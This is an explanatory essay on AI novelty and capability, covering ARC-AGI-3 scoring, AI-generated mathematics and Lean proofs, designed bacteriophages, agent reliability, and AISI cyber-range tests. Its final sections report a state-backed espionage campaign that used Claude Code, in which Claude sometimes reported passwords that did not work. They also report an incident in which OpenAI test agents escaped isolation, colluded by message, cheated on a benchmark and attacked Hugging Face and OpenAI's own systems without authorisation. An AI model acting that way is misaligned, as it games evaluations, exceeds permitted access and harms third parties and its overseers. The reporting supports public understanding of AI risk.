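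*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined the internal workings of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, as it solved Mystery Blocksworld puzzles, which disguise ordinary block puzzles by renaming the actions with unrelated words. GPT-4.1, which doesn't write long reasoning, scored 92 per cent on the ordinary puzzles and 18 per cent on the disguised ones. QwQ-32B lost much less accuracy on the disguised puzzles but typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve one. As it reasoned, its internal representation of a word such as "attack" gradually came to reflect what the action did in the puzzle. We wouldn't expect this change in a model that only matched familiar words.

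### Puzzles with no answer to look up

Renaming disguises a puzzle that may still be in the training data. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, creates new puzzles instead. Each puzzle in its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, shows a few examples of coloured grids changed by an unstated rule, which the solver has to apply to another grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

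The scoring compares how many actions a model and a person need, so a score of 50 per cent does not mean that a model finished half the games. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored only 48 per cent on the public ones.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models because it gives every company's model the same simple interface. Astra's widely reported score of 99.9 per cent came from a different harness, the Provider Adapter.

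The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. After each action in the Standard harness, the model loses any reasoning it did not write in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and summarizes long conversations. In July, OpenAI tried similar settings on the public games with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible, because a player who kept forgetting the reasons for its moves would find it hard to learn a game.

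Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison and admits that the outlet had made it too. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by about 55 points, so the other 37 points in the reported gap come from the change of harness. The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent is the better measure of progress.

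With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize also found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects, controls and rules, and used it to write multi-step plans. Nobody could have looked up the rules of these games, so retrieval in the ordinary sense can't explain the results.

Practice might explain some of the rise. Developers can train models on the 25 public games or on many others like them, and a high score doesn't show how much this training contributed. But a model that has practised on similar games still has to work out the rules of a new one, as a person who has played many games does. The benchmark also tests only games with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra could do as well in the much less orderly real world.

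## Results that no archive contained

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 knew the rules of every game before a model played it. An open problem in mathematics is a stricter test because it has no known solution for a model to find. Mathematicians can also check a proof without running an experiment. But someone has to establish that the problem is open, and in October 2025 OpenAI's staff mistook solved problems for open ones.

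### Ten problems with published solutions

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, some famous and some that hardly anyone had studied. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), ChatGPT wrote the code for the site at a time when using a chatbot for the mathematics itself still seemed far off.

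Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found papers that contained the solutions. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on Bloom's website means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that the mathematician Mark Sellke had earlier described the same problems as "listed as open", which was accurate.

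GPT-5 had retrieved the solutions, not generated them as Weil had announced. The retrieval was still useful, because old papers often describe a problem in unfamiliar terms, which makes them hard to find. The mathematician Terence Tao thought that literature searches were the most immediate use of AI in his field. According to a web page that Tao started, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the solved list over the following months. The tools mostly helped by finding old papers, but in many cases they combined existing theorems to get an answer.

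### Three grades of novelty

People who argue about whether a model has produced "something new" often mean different things by it. A *new combination* joins known facts or methods that nobody had joined before, as Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. A *new instance of a known type* belongs to a class that people already understand. A prime number larger than any on record is an example, since mathematicians already knew what a prime was and how to test for one. A *new idea* is a concept or technique that people can use on other problems, such as describing points by coordinates, which let mathematicians solve geometry problems with algebra.

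The boundaries are blurred, since coordinates also combined geometry with algebra. Reuse is probably the best practical sign of a new idea, and at least one AI result from before August 2026 meets that standard. Quanta Magazine reports that the solution used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within a few days.

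By then, mathematicians had accepted several AI results as new. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites the unit distance problem, in which Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the model generated the mathematical arguments while staff helped prepare the manuscripts. These examples were impressive, but companies choose which ones to announce.

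### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, set up a more systematic test. In August 2026 Bloom's website listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved. Epoch asked Bloom to select the most significant and difficult of these, and he chose 68. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. The selection also reduces the risk of repeating Weil's mistake, because a problem that many experts have studied is less likely to have a forgotten solution.

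Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, but it could use algebra software and consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. None of these models can have learned the solutions in training, because their training data ended in June 2026 at the latest, before anyone had solved any of the problems.

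*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) separately reports Epoch AI's less systematic attempts with Astra, which often had larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
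| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. Based on the figures in the table, the successful ones cost at most about $5,400, so nearly all the money went to failed attempts. A figure such as $47 for a solved problem makes the model look very cheap because it leaves out the cost of the problems the model couldn't solve.

The three per cent figure may also understate what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean is a large extra task. When an OpenAI model resolved the unit distance problem, the written proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code. Most of that code derived an older result that the written proof could cite.

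Astra disproved problem 74 by finding a counterexample, a single case that breaks a general claim. The problem already specifies what properties a counterexample must have, so this one is a new instance of a known type, though finding it may have taken an original method. Mathematicians will have to study the proofs before anyone can say whether they contain new ideas.

### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Scientific American found that nearly all came from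 a single agent answering a single prompt.

According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed in the manuscripts to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent. About 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. Only 78 results, or 21 per cent, were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs.

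If each of the 372 results answers a different one of the 4,000 problems, the claimed success rate is about 9 per cent including partial solutions, and about 6 per cent for full solutions alone. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems on which the model failed too. Without that list, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem are hard for the model.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and corrected 14 more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three, and the other two depended on it. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch, which reports on withdrawn research, that about half of the results were published without full verification. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that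 Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Correct results need not be interesting. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. That is one expert's quick judgement, but it suggests that mathematicians will use far less of this work than the number 722 implies.

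A 199-page paper makes a very large claim about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly 1/2. The paper claims a weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Earlier results had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region next to 1. OpenAI used more than its standard procedure for this result, and people edited the write-up.

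The zeta paper is probably best described as a new combination. It introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The result is still astonishing. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

### What a formal proof establishes

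Lean reduces an argument to steps so small that a program called the kernel can check each one mechanically. If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, whether the proof came from a person or a model, even one trying to cheat. Bugs in Lean itself are an exception, but Epoch expects them to cause very few false results. Epoch's checker also confirms that the proof uses only permitted assumptions and that its conclusion is exactly the statement that was to be proved.

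People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "greater than 2" when typing it into Lean, a model could disprove the statement, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. Lean would accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open. Bloom therefore reviewed the statements that Epoch had formalized by machine. In the October release, the zeta statement is only nine lines long and relies on a standard definition, which leaves little room for such a mistake. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in general matched the original problems.

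A Lean proof may also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for the motion of fluids and carries a $1 million prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a mathematician who learns the argument from the paper would be studying a proof that nobody has formally checked.

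The checker does not test for originality. If GPT-5 had translated its ten old solutions into Lean in October 2025, all of them could have passed.

Acceptance by a proof checker also doesn't mean that anyone understands the proof. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that a computer can't efficiently find even good approximate answers to many optimization problems unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the release, that almost no human seemed to have understood any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her, complained that the paper kept mentioning earlier work without explaining its relevance. Until someone can follow the argument, it will be unclear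 whether it contains a new idea or a very long combination of old ones.

### Checking since October

By 29 October, Epoch listed 17 of its 68 Erdős problems as solved, many of them by results OpenAI had released. OpenAI's unreleased model evidently did much better than Astra had in the benchmark run, but the two figures aren't comparable because OpenAI used its own procedure and budget and didn't require a Lean proof for every result.

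Later in October OpenAI said its model had also proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five physicists OpenAI had asked to assess the proof checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, and they accepted the proof on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They added that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version.

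The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. On this view, the model mostly supplied skilled labour for a programme that already existed. Witten thinks the other half of the problem, which has no such programme, is probably still far from a solution.

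Proof checking is getting faster. In September Anthropic used a swarm of agents to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, and in November it said it could do this in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Axiom Math, a start-up, formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. These projects produced millions of lines of new code for theorems that were already known.

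At the end of November, Infobae still put the share of OpenAI's October results with a Lean proof at about 42 per cent. The rest can be accepted only if experts read the manuscripts, and the writing makes this difficult. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* reports that one mathematician told a colleague he would have put a paper on one of his favourite problems straight in the bin.

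### Genomes for viruses that infect bacteria

Biologists write genomes as strings of letters, so developers can train a model on them much as they train language models on text. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using such a model, called Evo, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Doctors sometimes use bacteriophages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data.

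The researchers based their designs on ΦX174, a small virus that biologists have studied for decades. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

Nobody would get that success rate by choosing letters at random. The genome of ΦX174 has 5,386 letters, each with four possibilities, so the number of strings of that length has more than 3,200 digits, and nearly all of those strings would do nothing. But the designs all started from a known family of viruses, which made the search much easier. Measuring how much the model added would also require the success rate of skilled people designing such viruses without it.

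These viruses are new instances of a known type. No database contained their genomes, and they worked, so they pass the test of not having existed before. But they are new only in the limited way that most human inventions are. The researchers chose the virus family, the bacteria to infect and the standard of success, and the result required no new principle of biology.

### Who made the discovery?

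On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times.

Both statements could be true. "Helped" covers anything from suggesting the central idea to tidying a paragraph, and a model could contribute to a project whose main finding came from other people. Claude's contribution may also have depended largely on what the group had told it. A dated record of what the group already knew, what Claude received and what it wrote in reply would largely settle the question.

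A search of published work can't settle whether a result is new, because researchers know a great deal that they haven't published, some of it perhaps for years. A chatbot's results are even harder to judge because the people asking the questions are often experts, and a well-chosen question can give away much of the answer.

OpenAI faces a similar dispute over Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that Buckmaster also suggested mathematicians who use such models may have unknowingly supplied information that helped the AI finish first. An independent advisory group of mathematicians has asked AI companies to publish all the prompts they use and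 the models' reasoning. For the October release, OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the reasoning for only ten results.

Attribution is hard even when no one alleges copying. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own while rumours spread that an AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture. People and models working on the same problem from the same literature may solve it within weeks of each other without either having taken anything from the other.

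These disputes matter a lot for credit, prizes and judging how creative the models are, but less for risk. If a model turns an expert's half-finished idea into a working result, the result exists regardless of who deserves the credit. But if the model needed the expert's unpublished findings, a user without them might not get a similar result. A company's account of such a success can therefore overstate what the model would do for an ordinary person.

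### Checking against a list

Many safeguards work by comparing an item with a list of known dangers. Antivirus programs look for signatures of known malware, customs officers check schedules of banned drugs, and companies that make custom DNA compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. Lists suit a world in which people look things up, because a search engine can return only what somebody has already written, and a thorough enough list could in principle cover all the dangerous parts of it.

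A system that generates new items can produce something that isn't on any existing list. In 2022, researchers at an American company reported that software meant for discovering medicines could also propose toxic molecules, some of them apparently new. In 2025, a study led by Microsoft scientists found that software for screening DNA orders missed some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. The software's suppliers then improved it.

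People were finding ways around lists long before AI. Chemists who sold illegal drugs altered banned substances slightly so that the law no longer covered them, and in 1986 the US Congress responded by extending the ban to close chemical relatives. Generative software makes such variations quicker to produce and may require less skill from the user. A database performs a different operation, retrieving what has already been stored.

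Screeners could check what an item would do instead of what it resembles, as antivirus companies do when they watch how an unfamiliar program behaves. This is harder in biology and chemistry, where screeners have to predict the effects of something nobody has made, and wrong predictions either let dangerous items through or delay harmless orders. A longer list also helps if screeners use the same kind of software to find likely variants first.

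A safeguard based on a list of known threats can fail against a new instance of a known type, even if no new idea is involved. The biological evidence is strongest for this kind of novelty. So even if models have never had an original thought, it doesn't follow that the old safeguards are sufficient. Some AI companies therefore set separate thresholds for help with novel weapons.

Most new designs don't work, however, and researchers can't tell from the design alone which ones do. About 95 per cent of the bacteriophage designs failed, and King and Hie's team had to make and test them in a laboratory to find the 16 that worked.

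## Acting on a plan

A virus genome designed on a computer does nothing until somebody makes it in a laboratory. But when a task can be done entirely on computers, an agent (a model run in a loop with tools) can carry out its own plan.

### The agent loop

Suppose someone gives an agent the goal of repairing a website that stopped loading after an update. The software around the model, often called a scaffold, puts the goal and a description of the available tools into the model's input. The model then writes an action, such as a command to open the server's error log. The scaffold runs the command and adds the log to the input as an observation. The log shows that a file is missing, so the model writes a command to restore the file.

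The website now loads, but without its pictures. The model's next input includes this fault, so the model can write a correction. A program with a fixed list of steps would stop or carry on regardless. The loop continues until the agent reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or tokens.

Because the model's parameters stay fixed, the agent has to keep what it finds out in its input or in saved files. On long tasks, the scaffold has to summarize older entries to make room. If a summary leaves out a failed attempt, the agent may repeat the mistake.

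Correcting mistakes is often the hardest part of acting on a plan. Irregular, a company that tests models' computer-security skills, reports from its benchmark *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail to put them in order or to fix errors they caused. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, dismisses agents as a flock of parrots but accepts that they can keep rewriting code until it works. However, an agent can correct only the faults that show up in its observations, and Salvaggio warns that code can seem to work while hiding its mistakes.

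### Lists of flaws and archives of attack code

Attackers could look up software flaws and ways to exploit them long before language models existed. CVE, a public list of known flaws started in 1999, now has more than 300,000 entries. Public archives also hold tens of thousands of short programs that exploit particular flaws. Security staff and criminals both use these collections to find weak points in computer systems.

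To use the collections in an attack, someone has to find out what software a target runs and which version, select a flaw that affects that version, adapt the code and run it. The first attempt often fails, and that person then has to work out why.

Security professionals use the term "script kiddies" for unskilled attackers who run other people's programs. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) points out that such attackers couldn't exploit even known flaws unless a more skilled programmer had prepared the code. An agent can now write that code and run it on request.

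Their organization, RAND, had earlier asked people to solve security puzzles with the help of chatbots from August 2025. The participants had eight hours, and some had a background in cybersecurity, but they almost never solved the harder puzzles. In 2026 the researchers gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved every one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

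This suggests that the participants' difficulty was in acting on what the chatbot told them. But Claude Code also ran on newer models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the loop.

### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another over the internet. It reached about 6,000 machines, or a tenth of those connected, according to a rough estimate from the time. Nobody chose its targets or approved its steps, so it met the test of acting without a person, decades before chatbots.

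But Morris had written all of the worm's methods in advance. It tried a short list of ways into each machine, and if none worked, it couldn't look for another. Once administrators had closed those routes, it could no longer spread.

The worm did check whether a computer already had a copy, and if so it usually didn't add another. Administrators could have stopped it by making their machines falsely report a copy, so Morris programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven. That was often enough for copies to pile up until many machines became too slow to use, and the worm had no instruction for reducing the rate. An agent could in principle detect the overload and change its approach.

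The worm was small enough to run on the computers it infected, which gave it one advantage over most agents. Today's most capable agents depend on large models that run on specialized hardware, usually at the company that developed them, and that company can cut off an agent's access.

### Reliability over many steps

Small errors add up for an agent working alone, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. If every one of n steps must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then

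P(finishing) = pⁿ

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing 32 steps | Number of steps with roughly even odds of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.4% | 7 |
| 0.98 | 52.4% | 34 |
| 0.99 | 72.5% | 69 |

An agent that gets nine steps out of ten right would almost never finish a 32-step task. When an agent is already highly accurate, an improvement too small to notice on any single step makes a large difference over a long task. Raising accuracy from 98 to 99 per cent per step halves the errors and doubles the number of steps the agent has an even chance of finishing.

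The formula assumes that any error ends the attempt. If the agent instead notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors, its effective chance of getting past each step is

q = p + (1 − p)r

and its chance of finishing is qⁿ. An agent that gets 90 per cent of steps right and repairs four out of five errors has q = 0.98, so it finishes 32 steps 52 per cent of the time instead of 3 per cent. Recovering from errors can therefore help as much as avoiding them.

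Recovery can't help with a step that is completely beyond the agent, because every attempt will fail. Real steps also vary in difficulty, and an early mistake can make later ones harder. The formulas show why small gains matter, but they can't predict how an agent will do on a particular task.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit research organization that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish. It measures length by the time a human expert needs, because a count of steps would depend on how finely people divided the work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time human experts need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

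METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The researchers pay professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. A curve fitted to the results gives the chance of success for each length of task. In simplified form, for a task that takes a person time t,

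P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To take invented values, a model with h = 2 hours and b = 1 would succeed at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

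In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, as the formulas above would lead us to expect. Progress has since sped up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calculates from METR's data that the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. This rate amounts to about sevenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

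The measure has now reached its limit. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Researchers need enough tasks that are long enough to make a model fail in order to find the task length at which it fails half the time. AISI had the same problem with its cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

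METR's tasks also have clear instructions, and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to define. METR compares its results to what a new employee or freelancer could do, because experienced staff already know the project and would finish sooner.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

AISI tests longer sequences on simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company with about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to reach a protected database in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that uses ordinary security tools in a standard loop, with software that shortens its history so that it can keep working for up to 100 million tokens.

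AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports April 2026 results in which Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

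If all the steps were equally hard and no error could be repaired, finishing 3 times in 10 would require a success rate of about 96.3 per cent at each step, and finishing 6 times in 10 about 98.4 per cent. So an improvement of about two percentage points per step could double the number of completed attacks. The improvement was probably real, because the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the older one had never finished it. The difference between 3 and 6 successes in ten attempts could, on its own, be due to chance.

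A chart in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* shows that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing all 32 steps on average. Models that anyone can download were about seven months behind. The best of these, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says the results can't show whether such a model lacks the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

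The range has no defenders, and the agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. This matters a great deal for a system that relies on retrying. As an invented example, suppose an agent must complete 32 steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If nobody is watching and it can retry as often as it likes, it will always finish. If each failed attempt has a one in five chance of alerting someone who ends the attack, it finishes about 49 per cent of the time. If half of the failures raise the alarm, it finishes about 18 per cent of the time. An agent can therefore score highly on an undefended range and still fail often on a defended one.

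AISI therefore concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

### The hardened range

AISI later built harder ranges, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (1 December 2026), Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't deliberately plant a way in. The agent had to gain administrative control of the part of the network used for research.

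GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short one more. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done so well on the older range, failed every time. Mathur reports these counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that the models had no internet access during the tests, so they couldn't look anything up online. There was also no intended solution for them to have seen in training. They did know a lot about computer security in general, as any human expert would.

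In a technical report quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI wrote that the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Several features of the test made the attack easier. A mistake in the set-up let the agents reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to respond, and one of the usual Windows defences was switched off. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade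 a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real attackers had begun to use agents more than a year before the Zero Energy test. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published two months later, attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of the organizations.

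People chose the targets and decided when Claude could move from examining a system to attacking it, when it could use stolen passwords, and what data to keep. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work between these decisions. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings, so the person's share of the total time was at most about 14 per cent.

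The operators mostly used publicly available security tools, which any skilled attacker could already have downloaded. Claude did most of the campaign's work. It chose among the tools, ran them, read the results and decided what to try next, often on several targets at once. An attacker with only a library of tools would have to do all of this themselves.

Claude was also unreliable. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But the group had about 30 targets, so it could fail against many of them and still succeed against others.

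Nearly everything known about how the campaign worked comes from Anthropic, which could see only how the group used Claude. Anthropic doesn't name the victims or explain how it arrived at 80 to 90 per cent. It also doesn't establish how many of the intrusions this well-resourced group would have achieved without AI.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the tasks were impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

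OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but the agents got around both restrictions and began leaving each other messages. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, independently examined the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

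Many of the agents had already worked out the hidden answers by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents divided up the work and changed course when an approach failed. One handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Others gave up their own chance of finishing a task to run an experiment for the group. METR concluded that together they reached milestones a single agent probably couldn't have reached. They also got in one another's way, and during the period METR studied they never found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

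The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, but OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise an alarm until six days later, after the agents had gone on to attack OpenAI's own systems.

People directed this attack far less than they directed the espionage campaign. OpenAI's staff set the original tasks, and the instructions allowed agents to exploit only the specified flaw. Nobody selected Hugging Face as a target or approved the attack, and some agents wrote in their reasoning that it was probably unauthorized before continuing. But people created the conditions for it by turning off some safeguards for the test and giving agents tasks that couldn't be solved. OpenAI also says that earlier training had rewarded some similar rule-breaking, which may have made the behaviour more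 likely.

The independent investigation supports the account of what the agents did and why, but the researchers didn't assess how far the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, so that part of the account relies on the companies' own reports. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential details from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them.

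## Trials of chatbots against the internet alone

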